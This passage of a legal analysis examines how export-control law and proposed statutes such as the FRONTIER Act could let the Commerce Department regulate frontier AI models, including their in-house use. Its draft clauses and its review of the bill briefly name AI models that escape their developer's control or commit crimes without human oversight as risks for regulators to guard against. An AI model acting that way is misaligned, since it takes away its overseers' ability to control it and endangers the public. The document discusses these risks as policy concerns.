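A weak legal argument may be enough for Commerce, because Congress has shielded export controls from most court challenges. Functions under ECRA "shall not be subject to" the APA's main sections on rulemaking and judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821), with narrow exceptions, such as for the procedure on civil penalties. The excluded sections include 553, on notice and comment, and 706, on setting agency actions aside.

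Lutnick's finding about military intelligence would have been easy to challenge under the APA because he did not explain it, but ECRA prevents challengers from using the APA to demand a better explanation.

The earlier export statute, in the U.S. Code section *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, contains the same exemption but also provides that the government should, where practicable, propose its export regulations first and give the public a "meaningful opportunity" to comment. Section 4821 has no such provision. It does require the president to notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations, but this requirement does not cover a letter to one company, because such a letter does not amend the regulations.

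The exemption doesn't remove every legal limit. The comment period in section 4817(a) is part of ECRA itself, so it still applies. A company can also raise constitutional objections, or argue that an official acted outside any power the statute gives (*ultra vires*). A Chinese textile company made this kind of argument and lost in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (D.C. Cir. 2022), after Commerce restricted exports to it over human rights abuses. *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney 2025) reports that the court found ECRA lets the Secretary take other actions necessary to carry it out, even though its list of threats omits human rights.

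An *ultra vires* claim is very hard to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared it to a "Hail Mary pass" in football. The challenger generally has to show that the agency violated a specific prohibition in the statute, and an ordinary mistake about what a word means is not enough.

*Loper Bright* rests mainly on section 706 of the APA, which does not apply to functions under ECRA, so strictly speaking its holding does not cover export controls. That would not bring back *Chevron* deference, which the Court overruled entirely. The majority also relied on judges' traditional duty to say what the law is, a point Moloney emphasizes, and a court that had to decide what "release" means would probably still look for the best reading. But in an *ultra vires* case, the court might never have to decide, because it could reject the claim by finding that Commerce's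 reading was not plainly wrong. Commerce's position would then be at least as strong as it was under *Chevron*.

Moloney argues that *Loper Bright* gives companies an opening to challenge BIS, but expects courts to keep upholding the agency's broad national security findings because those depend on facts and expertise. Section 4821 narrows that opening further. Judges would be reluctant to second-guess a finding that Fable 5 was dangerous, but they don't need security expertise to decide whether reading an answer on a screen is a "release", so her prediction helps Commerce less on that question.

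A challenger might therefore do better with the procedural argument about section 4817 than with the more interesting one about remote access. Congress fairly plainly required a public process for identifying technologies, and skipping it looks more like breaking a clear command than misreading a vague word. Even if that argument succeeded, Commerce could still rely on section 744.22.

The major questions doctrine does not come from the APA, so section 4821 leaves it in place, although the justices disagree about whether it applies to foreign affairs. A company could also defy an order and argue, if prosecuted, that it had exported nothing. The judge would then have to interpret the statute, but few executives would risk prosecution to get that ruling.

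### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic negotiated with Commerce instead of suing, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in federal court in Washington, D.C., on June 23. Legion, a San Jose company, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company is American but that its developers include Canadians working from Canada. Legion described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

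MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claims the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and IEEPA and violated the APA. Legion asked the court to vacate the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction.

The Canadian developers make Legion a better plaintiff than most customers. The government could argue that Anthropic's American users lost access only because Anthropic chose to shut the models off for everyone, but the order covered the Canadians directly. The APA claim is the weakest part of the suit because of the exemption in section 4821, which also threatens the request for vacatur, a remedy courts usually grant under section 706. Legion's argument that ECRA does not reach remote access is much stronger on the merits, but the court might review it only under the demanding *ultra vires* test.

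The models became available again eight days after Legion sued, and no ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026. The government can argue that the case is moot. Legion could answer that a defendant does not normally end a case just by stopping the challenged conduct, particularly when it has reserved the right to resume. Even a complete win for Legion on remote access would leave open whether Commerce can restrict employees who handle weights, because Legion's developers never had the weights.

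### What ECRA can reach inside a company

The table shows how ECRA would apply to some things a developer might do with a model it never releases, assuming BIS has validly imposed a license requirement on the model's weights.

| What happens inside the company | Does ECRA reach it? |
|---|---|
| The company copies the weights to its own data center abroad | Yes, as an export |
| A foreign engineer in the United States works directly with the weights | Probably, as a deemed export |
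| A foreign engineer in the United States only sends prompts and reads answers | Probably not, unless an answer is itself controlled technology |
| US citizens and permanent residents use the model in the United States to do AI research | No |
| The model runs experiments in the United States by itself, and only US citizens see the results | No |

ECRA has one power over Americans that does not depend on an export. It requires the president to control the activities of "United States persons" relating to six subjects: nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, plants for making chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. This could matter if a company's staff used a model to help design a missile. But AI research is not on the list, and a court would be unlikely to add it because Congress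 named the subjects specifically.

Commerce might also cite the Secretary's power to take other necessary actions, which helped it in *Changji Esquel*. But that case concerned exports to a foreign company. A power to take actions necessary to carry out an export statute does not easily extend to research that involves no foreign person and never leaves the country.

ECRA would therefore give very little support to Part C of the example rule, which requires approval before a developer uses a model to automate AI research. BIS could refuse a license for foreign engineers to handle the weights, but the developer could continue with American ones or give more of the work to the model. An AI system is not a "foreign person", so the statute covers less of the research as models do more of it.

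Parts A and B, on reporting and on testing and security, have slightly better prospects because ECRA lets Commerce attach conditions to a license. If a developer wanted its foreign engineers to work with the weights, BIS could perhaps require the developer to secure the weights against theft and report who had access. BIS would find it harder to justify a condition about dangerous capabilities that was unrelated to the foreign engineers. A developer that needed no license would not have to accept any conditions.

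Commerce may still get more by negotiation than it could by rule. Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and report malicious activity resemble parts of A and B, although they mostly concern released models. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned at the July hearing that BIS has tools to restrict a model's spread if its developer does not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. A company with customers abroad has good reason to cooperate even if it doubts those tools are lawful, and Commerce could use that pressure to ask about in-house models as well. But an agreement made under pressure does not give Commerce powers that Congress withheld, and a developer that refused to cooperate could still make Commerce show where ECRA covers in-house research by Americans.

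## How to draft a statute that would survive

Most of the legal objections to the example rule arise because no statute contains the necessary wording, which Congress could supply. But broad wording invites court challenges, and precise wording about AI may be out of date within a few years.

Suppose that a bill contained only this clause:

> The Secretary of Commerce shall promote the safe deployment of frontier models, and may issue such regulations as are necessary to carry out this section.

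If Commerce issued the example rule under this clause, a developer would have good arguments against every part of it. "Deployment" usually means releasing a model to users, so Part A (reports) might not cover a model that stays in-house. The clause doesn't define "frontier model", and its general rulemaking power probably doesn't let Commerce settle the term's meaning. The clause doesn't mention tests or security, which Part B requires. It doesn't mention approval either, so Part C (approval before a model automates AI research) would almost certainly fail under the major questions doctrine. The word "safe" gives Commerce little guidance on how much risk to tolerate, so the developer would also have a nondelegation argument.

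### Naming the activity and the powers

The simplest repair is to say that the law covers in-house work:

> (a) This section applies to the training of a frontier model, and to its use by or for its developer, whether or not the developer ever releases it.

Subsection (a) has only one plausible reading on this point, so it would withstand a *Loper Bright* challenge. The words "by or for" stop a developer from avoiding the law by moving the work to a contractor. However, listing the covered activities implies that others are not covered, so Congress has to anticipate every activity it wants to cover.

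The bill should then grant each power separately:

> (b) The Secretary may by regulation require a developer to:
> (1) report its training runs and its internal uses of frontier models;
> (2) test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and secure it against theft and misuse, before using it internally; and
> (3) obtain the Secretary's approval before using a frontier model to automate AI research.

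This meets the requirements of the major questions doctrine. Justice Gorsuch wants specific language from Congress, and paragraph (3) describes the power in almost the same words as Part C. It would probably satisfy even people who want a stricter doctrine. *Congress, Not Agencies, Should Answer Major Policy Questions* (Bakst 2024), a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, proposed amending the APA so that agencies would need clear authority for several kinds of rules, including any that reshape an industry or cost $300 million a year. Under that plan, an agency could still approve products in advance if Congress had plainly authorized it.

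Granting the powers in three separate paragraphs also lets Commerce defend Part A without addressing Part C. If the bill instead had a single power to "require reports, tests or other measures", a developer could argue that reading it to cover approval would make the whole clause alarmingly broad.

Separate grants carry a political risk because paragraph (3) would be the obvious provision to give up in exchange for votes. Its removal could leave Commerce worse off than if nobody had proposed it. If Commerce later required very demanding tests under paragraph (2) to get much the same result, a developer would point out that Congress had considered an approval power and rejected it.

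Congress could also grant an agency the power a court found it lacked. Christopher Walker, a law professor, proposed a fast procedure for this in a 2023 article for the Cato Institute. When a court rejected a rule under the major questions doctrine, Congress could pass a resolution giving the agency the authority it had claimed, with only a simple majority needed in the Senate. The agency could then reissue the rule, in some cases without taking comments again. The president would still have to sign the resolution or Congress would have to override a veto, so the procedure would help little if a new president opposed the rule. It also wouldn't help if the agency had lost under the nondelegation doctrine.

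### Three ways to define a frontier model

The bill still needs to define which models it covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares several tests. The most common is how much computing power a developer uses to train a model.

A developer can estimate how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, and an inspector can check the figure afterwards, so a statutory threshold based on computing power would leave a court little to interpret. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and a model's abilities are only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. As algorithms improve, developers can get the same abilities from less computing power, so a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models.

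*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, uses OpenAI's o1-mini to show how a threshold based on training compute can miss a capable model. This small model from 2024 was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models, but its training almost certainly used fewer than the 10²⁶ operations that several proposals had set as their threshold. The paper also lists questions that a threshold leaves open, such as whether failed training runs count. Another of these questions is especially awkward for a law on in-house research. A developer might use a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then train a successor that falls below the threshold. A simple compute test would not cover the successor, even though it might be the more capable of the two.

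A capability test is based on what the model can do, which is closer to what Congress presumably cares about, and better algorithms do not make it obsolete. But nobody can measure a model's abilities reliably until it exists, so the test works badly for reports on planned training runs. It works better for Part C, because by then the developer has a finished model to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the test would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring the model under the law. Congress could reduce this problem by having someone other than the developer do the testing.

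Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a statute that defines which companies it covers rather than which models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Regulators can then look at all of a covered company's risky activities, including some that do not depend on any single model, such as how it guards its algorithms or screens new employees. They can also consider how two models might be more dangerous together than apart.

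Defining covered companies by their spending would solve a problem with the phrase "frontier model." A small model that a company trains only to run AI experiments might not count as a frontier model, but it would still belong to a covered company. Spending also changes more slowly than technology, and legislators find it easier to follow.

The company test also has gaps. A developer with a clever method might build a dangerous model for far less than $1 billion. A large developer might divide its spending among affiliates, although Congress can address this by counting the affiliates' spending together. The sample text also replaces some of the old ambiguity with new ambiguity, because it counts only research aimed at models with abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a court might have to decide what that means.

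| Test | Can a developer apply it before training? | What it tends to miss | How well it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Yes, approximately | Efficient models with dangerous abilities | Badly |
| Capability | Not reliably | Abilities that nobody has tested for | Fairly well, if the tests improve |
| Company spending | Yes | Dangerous models from cheaper developers | Better than computing power |

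The Institute's paper mentions two other possibilities. The number of users can indicate how much harm a model might do, but it is a poor test for models without outside users. A more promising idea comes from the Toxic Substances Control Act, which treats a chemical as new if it isn't on the EPA's list of chemicals already made in the United States. An AI statute could similarly cover any model more capable than those the government had already studied. Models would then leave the category as regulators came to understand them, though somebody would still have to decide when that had happened.

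### Who may change the definition

The example bill could use the company test to decide who is covered, and leave the definition of a model mostly to Commerce:

> (c) A "developer" is a company that, together with its affiliates, spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Until the Secretary adopts a different definition by regulation, a "frontier model" is a model that a developer trains with more than 10²⁶ operations.
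>
> (d) In defining "frontier model", the Secretary shall consider the computing power used to train and run a model, its performance on dangerous tasks, and its ability to do AI research. A model need not meet every criterion, and the definition need not refer to computing power.

A fixed definition would be safer in court, since a developer could not accuse Commerce of misreading a number that Congress had chosen, but it could quickly become useless. The Institute describes how US export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could theoretically perform per second. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, and the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best".

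Letting an agency update a number is therefore not enough. The last version of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency change the computing threshold starting in 2027, but not replace it with another test. If computing power had stopped mattering, the agency would have had to ask the legislature for a new test.

Subsection (d) avoids this by giving Commerce delegated discretion over the whole term, which is also the main answer to a *Loper Bright* challenge.

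A court may refuse to believe that Congress meant to grant so much discretion. The Institute imagines a licensing law that lets BIS define the covered models by a "set of technical conditions". BIS uses a computing threshold for ten years, then tries to add a capability test to cover a new kind of AI that needs very little computing power to train. A skeptical court might hold that Congress had not clearly authorized such a large expansion of the licensing system. The last sentence of subsection (d) is meant to answer this argument by showing that Congress expected the measure to change.

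The draft includes the words "need not meet every criterion" because the Supreme Court in *Consumers' Research* treated a similar list as a set of requirements. If a court read this list the same way, the statute would not cover the small research model, because it uses too little computing power.

The bill would be easier to defend because Commerce could not change the $1 billion figure. A developer could not claim that Commerce might someday extend the law to every company that uses AI, and small companies would have less reason to oppose the bill. But a dangerous developer that fell below the figure would remain outside the law until Congress acted. Any firm limit carries some risk of this kind, and it seems better to accept that risk when limiting which companies are covered than when limiting which technology is covered.

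Even with discretion, Commerce might be slow, and White House review can add months to the usual rulemaking process. Congress could set a deadline for new definitions, shorten the comment period or waive the review, but Commerce would then have less evidence for defending its definition.

### A purpose and a limit

Subsections (a) to (d) would tell Commerce what it may regulate, but not why or how strictly. To satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, the bill needs an intelligible principle:

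> (e) The Secretary shall use these powers only to reduce the risk that a frontier model causes mass casualties or escapes its developer's control, and shall require no more than is requisite for that purpose. The Secretary shall decide each application for approval within 60 days, and shall grant it unless a substantial risk of such harm would remain.

The bill borrows "requisite" from the air quality statute in *Whitman* because the word sets both an upper and a lower limit. The bill's second sentence sets a separate standard for approval, the greatest of the three powers. It also puts the burden on Commerce, which would have to find a substantial risk before refusing approval.

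These limits would also help somewhat under the major questions doctrine, because a judge may more readily believe that Congress meant to create an approval system if the bill describes how the system should work.

But each limit gives a developer something to sue over. Commerce could not use the bill against fraud or job losses, however serious they became. Sixty days might be too short to evaluate a new kind of model, and Congress would have to say what happens if Commerce misses the deadline. Automatic approval would reward a developer for submitting a complicated application, while automatic refusal would let Commerce block research by doing nothing.

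### Defaults that apply when there is no rule

A developer that persuades a court to set aside a rule normally goes back to having no duties, so it has little to lose by suing. In *Statutory Hammers*, Lipton (2026) argues that Congress should change this by writing strict default rules, which lawyers call hammers, into its statutes. A hammer takes effect if the agency has not issued a rule by a certain date. Lipton, who works at the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank that favors strong regulation of business, names AI as one of the subjects on which Congress should use hammers.

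Lipton's main evidence is a comparison of two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. For mortgages, Congress wrote strict lending standards into the act and let a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, adjust them. Many of the standards would take effect automatically if the Bureau had not issued rules within 18 months of opening. Lenders sent the Bureau a great deal of data and won some changes, such as different fee limits for small loans. By Lipton's account, nobody sued, and mortgage industry groups later asked the Supreme Court to preserve the rules.

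Congress required debit card fees to be "reasonable and proportional" to a bank's costs but gave no number. The Federal Reserve proposed a cap of 12 cents per transaction, then set it at 21 cents plus a small percentage. Merchants sued in Washington, D.C., and lost. Others later brought the *Corner Post* case in North Dakota, where a judge vacated the rule in 2025. If that ruling survives the appeal, there will be no cap until the Federal Reserve writes a new one. Lipton suggests that Congress should have set a default of about 10 cents.

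The comparison supports a narrower claim than Lipton makes. The debit-card plaintiffs were merchants who wanted lower fees, and a strict default would have given them more reason to sue, because winning would have brought back the 10-cent cap. Hammers discourage lawsuits by the companies a rule restricts, but may encourage lawsuits by the people it protects. This risk is smaller for AI, because few people other than developers would have standing to sue.

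For the example bill, a default might say:

> (f) Whenever no regulation under subsection (b)(1) is in force, a developer shall report to the Secretary every quarter on each frontier model that it is training or using. Whenever no regulation under subsection (b)(2) is in force, a developer shall not use a frontier model internally until an independent evaluator has tested it for the risks in subsection (e).

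"Whenever no regulation is in force" covers cases where Commerce never issues a regulation, where it repeals one, and where a court strikes one down. Because Congress itself imposes these duties, a developer could not argue that Commerce had exceeded its authority by creating them. The developer could still raise constitutional objections, such as a claim that the duties restricted speech.

A statutory default would also help if courts could grant relief only to the company that sued. A developer that won its case would still have to meet the statutory duties, so it would gain less of an advantage over its competitors.

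The bill sets no default for Part C. The obvious default would be a ban on using AI to automate research until Commerce had a system for approving it. That would give developers a very strong reason to want a workable rule, but it might also stop their research for a year or more, and Congress probably wouldn't agree to it. A milder default would require developers to notify Commerce a month in advance.

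Defaults go out of date, as other statutory details do. An agency with the power to adjust a default can also weaken it. Lipton thinks this happened with credit card late fees, where Congress set a standard and let regulators declare certain fees presumptively lawful. Every card company now seems to rely on the regulators' figures, probably because the standard itself is stricter. Congress could forbid Commerce to adopt anything weaker than the default, but Commerce could not then fix a default that turned out to be too harsh.

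### Severability, and where and when to sue

Two further clauses do not answer any of the three doctrines. They limit the damage from a successful challenge, and the number of challenges.

> (g) If a court holds any provision of this section, or of a regulation under it, invalid, the rest remains in force.

Courts usually follow a severability clause like this one if the remaining provisions can work without the invalid one. If a court struck down Part C, Parts A and B could clearly continue. But Commerce would also have to justify each part separately. A severability clause would not have helped in the electric motor case, because the calculation of benefits had included the disputed motors.

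The clause could also give Commerce more freedom than Congress intended if a court struck down one of the limits in subsection (e) but left the approval power in place. Congress could prevent this by providing that the approval power ends if a court strikes down any of those limits.

> (h) A person may challenge a regulation under this section only in the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, and only within 60 days after its publication. No one may challenge the regulation later, including as a defense in an enforcement case.

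The Clean Air Act has a similar provision for national rules. This clause would stop challengers from choosing a friendly court, or from trying a second court after losing in the first, as the merchants did with debit-card fees. It would also replace the six-year period that, under *Corner Post*, starts afresh for each new company. The clause's last sentence matters because the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) that a deadline for challenging an agency's order does not stop a defendant from disputing the agency's reading of the law in a later case unless Congress expressly says it does.

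If the statute set a deadline for challenging rules, a company founded in 2034 would have to obey a 2027 rule that it never had a chance to contest, and it might argue that this denied it due process. The Clean Air Act reduces this problem by allowing a later challenge when new grounds arise. A similar exception would make sense for AI, although the technology changes so quickly that developers might use it often.

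### Could Congress tell courts to defer?

Congress could also bring back *Chevron* for a single statute by directing courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of particular provisions, as Bullock suggested shortly before the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright*.

The best argument that such a clause would be constitutional is that *Loper Bright* relied mainly on section 706 of the APA, which Congress wrote and can make exceptions to. The clause should name section 706, because the APA provides that a later statute changes it only if it does so expressly.

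The argument against a clause requiring courts to defer is that *Loper Bright* also described interpreting the law as the job of judges under the Constitution. Justice Thomas wrote separately that *Chevron* violated the separation of powers, and Justice Gorsuch expressed similar views. The majority accepted that Congress may, within constitutional limits, give an agency a choice, such as letting Commerce choose a definition. Ordering a judge to adopt a reading she thinks is wrong goes further. The Court has not ruled on such a clause since *Loper Bright*, and a cautious drafter would assume it might fail.

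The clause would add nothing for "frontier model", because subsection (d) already gives Commerce the choice. It would help with terms that nobody thought to list. For example, the bill does not define "automate", so a developer might say that it has not automated its research as long as one employee approves each experiment. Justice Kagan worried about this kind of gap when she asked who should complete an AI statute.

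Congress could fill most such gaps more conventionally by adding a provision that lets the Secretary define any term in the section by regulation. The Court expressly accepted this form of delegation in *Loper Bright*, so it has a much firmer legal basis than a command to defer. Commerce would still have to stay within the range of each word's ordinary meaning. It could decide how much human involvement keeps research from counting as automated, but it could not define "developer" to include a hospital.

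Neither version would satisfy the major questions doctrine, because a power to define terms is not clear authorization for an extraordinary power. A bill might instead tell courts not to apply the doctrine. Bakst lists the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024), a draft with a permit system for advanced AI, among proposals that would weaken the doctrine. Justice Barrett treats the doctrine as a way to understand what Congress meant, so she might give such an instruction some weight. Justice Gorsuch thinks it protects constitutional limits, which Congress cannot waive. Paragraph (b)(3) is safer because it satisfies the doctrine.

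### Independent regulators after Trump v. Slaughter

The example bill gives its powers to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can fire at any time. Someone worried about political pressure might prefer an independent commission of experts, but Congress has had much less ability to create one since June 29, 2026.

The FTC was the model for independent commissions. Its statute let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In March 2025, President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

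In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be able to remove the officials who use it on his behalf. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress and presidents had relied on independent agencies for more than a century.

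The ruling formally concerned only the FTC. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress probably can't protect the members of any commission that uses executive power from removal, and executive power includes making rules for private companies. A commission with the powers in subsection (b) would clearly use it. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court accepted removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, but it relied on the special history of central banking, which an AI commission would not share. A board that only gave technical advice might still have some independence, because the Court did not decide what protection Congress can give to officials without executive power.

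Any discretion Congress gives an AI commission would therefore ultimately belong to the president. A new administration could replace the commissioners and have them redefine "frontier model", subject to the usual procedure. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) predicts that policy will become more volatile as presidents replace agency leaders. In his concurrence, Gorsuch also raised a concern about favoritism, describing a business that falls out of favor with the White House and faces one agency after another. An AI developer that needed approval for its research would be especially vulnerable.

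Gorsuch concluded that the Court should use the nondelegation and major questions doctrines more vigorously, because the president now holds broad powers that Congress gave to independent experts. No other justice joined him. Justice Kavanaugh had suggested a stricter nondelegation test for agencies that the president doesn't control, but that argument may matter less after the decision because few such agencies will remain.

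Congress can still restrain a commission through its procedures. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote, so that the president's party would need support from the other side. A voting rule alone might not achieve much, because the president could fire the members who disagreed. After the 2025 firings, the FTC had only Republican commissioners. If the statute also required a quorum of four of five members, such firings would leave the commission unable to act. A president who wanted no regulation would normally welcome that, but with defaults like those in subsection (f), developers' basic duties would continue.

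A drafter should probably leave out removal protection rather than hope that the Court will make another exception. Paul, Weiss, a law firm, notes that the Court did not decide whether the FTC's other powers can survive without the invalid removal protection. A developer could argue that the whole AI statute must fall because Congress would never have given an AI commission so much power if it had known that the president would control it. If Congress does include the protection, the statute should say that the commission keeps its powers even if a court strikes the protection down.

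*Slaughter* also affects how much discretion Congress may want to grant. Gorsuch repeated his warning that a president can veto any attempt to take a power back. Congress could avoid this by making the approval power in paragraph (b)(3) expire after, say, five years. A president who wanted to keep it would then have to persuade Congress to renew it. The program might lapse, as the DPA has, but Congress could reduce that risk by making the reporting duty permanent and letting only the approval power expire.

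## How enacted and proposed AI statutes measure up

Several federal bills would give the Commerce Department power over advanced AI models, but none had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. California, New York and Illinois already have their own laws.

Four questions are useful for comparing these texts: whether the statute mentions in-house use, who defines the models it covers, what limits the agency, and which challenge to the agency's power would be strongest if a developer sued.

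### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a 74-page bill that Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July with Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill has three sponsors from each party and went to committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

The bill grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the draft a true compromise, meaning that "everyone hates it". LawAI advised Congress to pass something similar, with somewhat stronger federal powers and less preemption of state law.

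The July bill plainly covers in-house use. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and it mentions internal use separately in the provisions that cover it. A large developer would have to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining, among other things, how it decides whether to use a model internally. It would also have to send Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

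The bill covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", so a developer's one remaining, narrow argument would be that a model running in a single California building is not used in interstate commerce. In *Jones v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that an arson statute with similar wording did not cover a private home. But nobody was using that home for business, as a company does when it uses a model to build its next product. Accepting the argument would also make most of the bill's references to internal use pointless, so a court would probably reject it.

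Congress itself would define the covered "frontier models" as general-purpose models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by training in stages, as it might have under the 2024 reporting proposal. The bill would not cover the small model trained only to run AI experiments, both because it uses too little computing power and because it is not designed for general use.

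Commerce could raise the threshold but never lower it. This protects small companies from a regulator who wants to expand the program. But the restriction is in the wrong direction, because the bill tells Commerce to consider improvements in algorithms when it reviews the threshold, and those are mostly a reason to lower it.

More surprisingly, most of the duties may not apply to a company that releases nothing. They cover only "large" developers, defined as those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years and also had more than $50 million in revenue. A well-funded laboratory that keeps all its models in-house may have almost no revenue, so it could spend $20 billion without having to publish a framework or report on its internal use. It would still have to report serious incidents, and Commerce could still issue an emergency order against it.

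The bill also has a drafting error. It numbers its definitions, but later provisions cite them by letter, so the provision letting Commerce raise the computing threshold refers to a "subsection (l) of section 2" that does not exist. A court would very likely read this as the twelfth definition, "frontier model," because L is the twelfth letter.

### What the new regulator could require

The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security make rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls this power "narrow", which is fair because the bill grants it subject by subject, without a general power to issue whatever rules are necessary to carry out the act. In Hickman and Wildermuth's terms, these are mostly specific delegations, so a court should give the Under Secretary considerable freedom within each subject and very little outside it.

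The most important grant is the power to set "minimum requirements" for the frameworks. A developer must comply with its own framework, so anything the Under Secretary requires the framework to include becomes binding. Suppose the Under Secretary required every framework to promise that no model would automate AI research without Commerce's approval. Formally, this would regulate the contents of a document, but it would have the same effect as Part C of the example rule, which requires such approval directly.

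A developer should win that case, because the bill lists what a framework has to explain but doesn't clearly let the Under Secretary decide what those explanations say. A court would also be reluctant to read a provision about paperwork as authorizing a licensing system for research, particularly under the major questions doctrine.

A rule requiring frameworks to include tests before internal use, as in Part B, would be a closer case. The bill already requires a large developer to assess each model's dangerous capabilities and to review the results when deciding whether to use the model. The Under Secretary could argue that a minimum standard for those tests is just a detail of that requirement.

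Part A would fare worse than one might expect. The bill requires reports on incidents and on risks from internal use, but not on each training run. The Under Secretary's separate power over reports covers their format and procedure.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line among the bill's definitions creates the Under Secretary. That could be a constitutional problem because the line lets the Secretary of Commerce fill the post without Senate confirmation. The Constitution allows this only for "inferior" officers, whose work a superior supervises. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court held that officers were inferior where a department head could remove them at will and review their decisions. The bill does not protect the Under Secretary from removal, so the appointment is probably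 valid. Congress could reduce the risk by stating that the Secretary may review the Under Secretary's rules.

### Private verifiers

The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor that Commerce licenses. This tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions, including those for internal use, ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree, particularly if the main benefit is faster AI research.

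The developer must respond to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier must then give an opinion on the response. But the bill does not expressly require the developer to follow the recommendations. As long as they are only advice, a private delegation challenge would be weak.

The Under Secretary could change this, because the bill calls for rules on the circumstances "mandating corrective action". If those rules made every recommendation binding and gave developers no appeal to Commerce, the private delegation objection would become the best argument against them.

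The verification duty also depends on the administration's cooperation. It would begin a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier, so an administration that disliked the program could stop it by licensing nobody. The duty to publish a framework is less vulnerable because it would begin a year after enactment even if Commerce had issued no rules, much like the statutory defaults that Lipton recommends.

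### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model if that activity presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill would authorize such orders so clearly that a major questions challenge would very probably fail. Unless the Secretary provided otherwise, an order would also cover later models trained largely on the first model's outputs, possibly including a successor below the computing threshold.

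The Secretary could start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination and last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger was too urgent. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

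Under this bill, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. If no final order followed, a court might never decide whether the Secretary had read the statute correctly. Commerce's June 2026 order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, and a provisional order that short could easily end before anyone could challenge it on other grounds.

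Once a case reached court, the best argument would probably concern the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one of several listed ways, to a disaster such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Read literally, the definition requires only that the risk exist now, even if the disaster is years away. Any model that might someday help a terrorist make a biological weapon could qualify.

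A developer would answer that "imminent" must add something to the definition. It could cite *Bond v. United States* (2014), in which the Supreme Court considered the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" even though Congress had defined the term. The literal reading follows the definition, but the short deadlines and the word "emergency" favor the developer. Congress could settle the question by specifying how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

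Under either reading, Commerce would have to connect automated research to one of the listed dangers before halting it, and the speed of the research alone would not be enough. The listed dangers are help with weapons, crimes that a model commits without human oversight, and a model that escapes control.

The bill would also take some power away from the government. Its emergency section would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An export-control letter that relied substantially on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue despite the exemption that normally shields export controls. Commerce could try to avoid this limit by citing another reason, such as a risk that foreign military intelligence would get the model.

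### What people made of it

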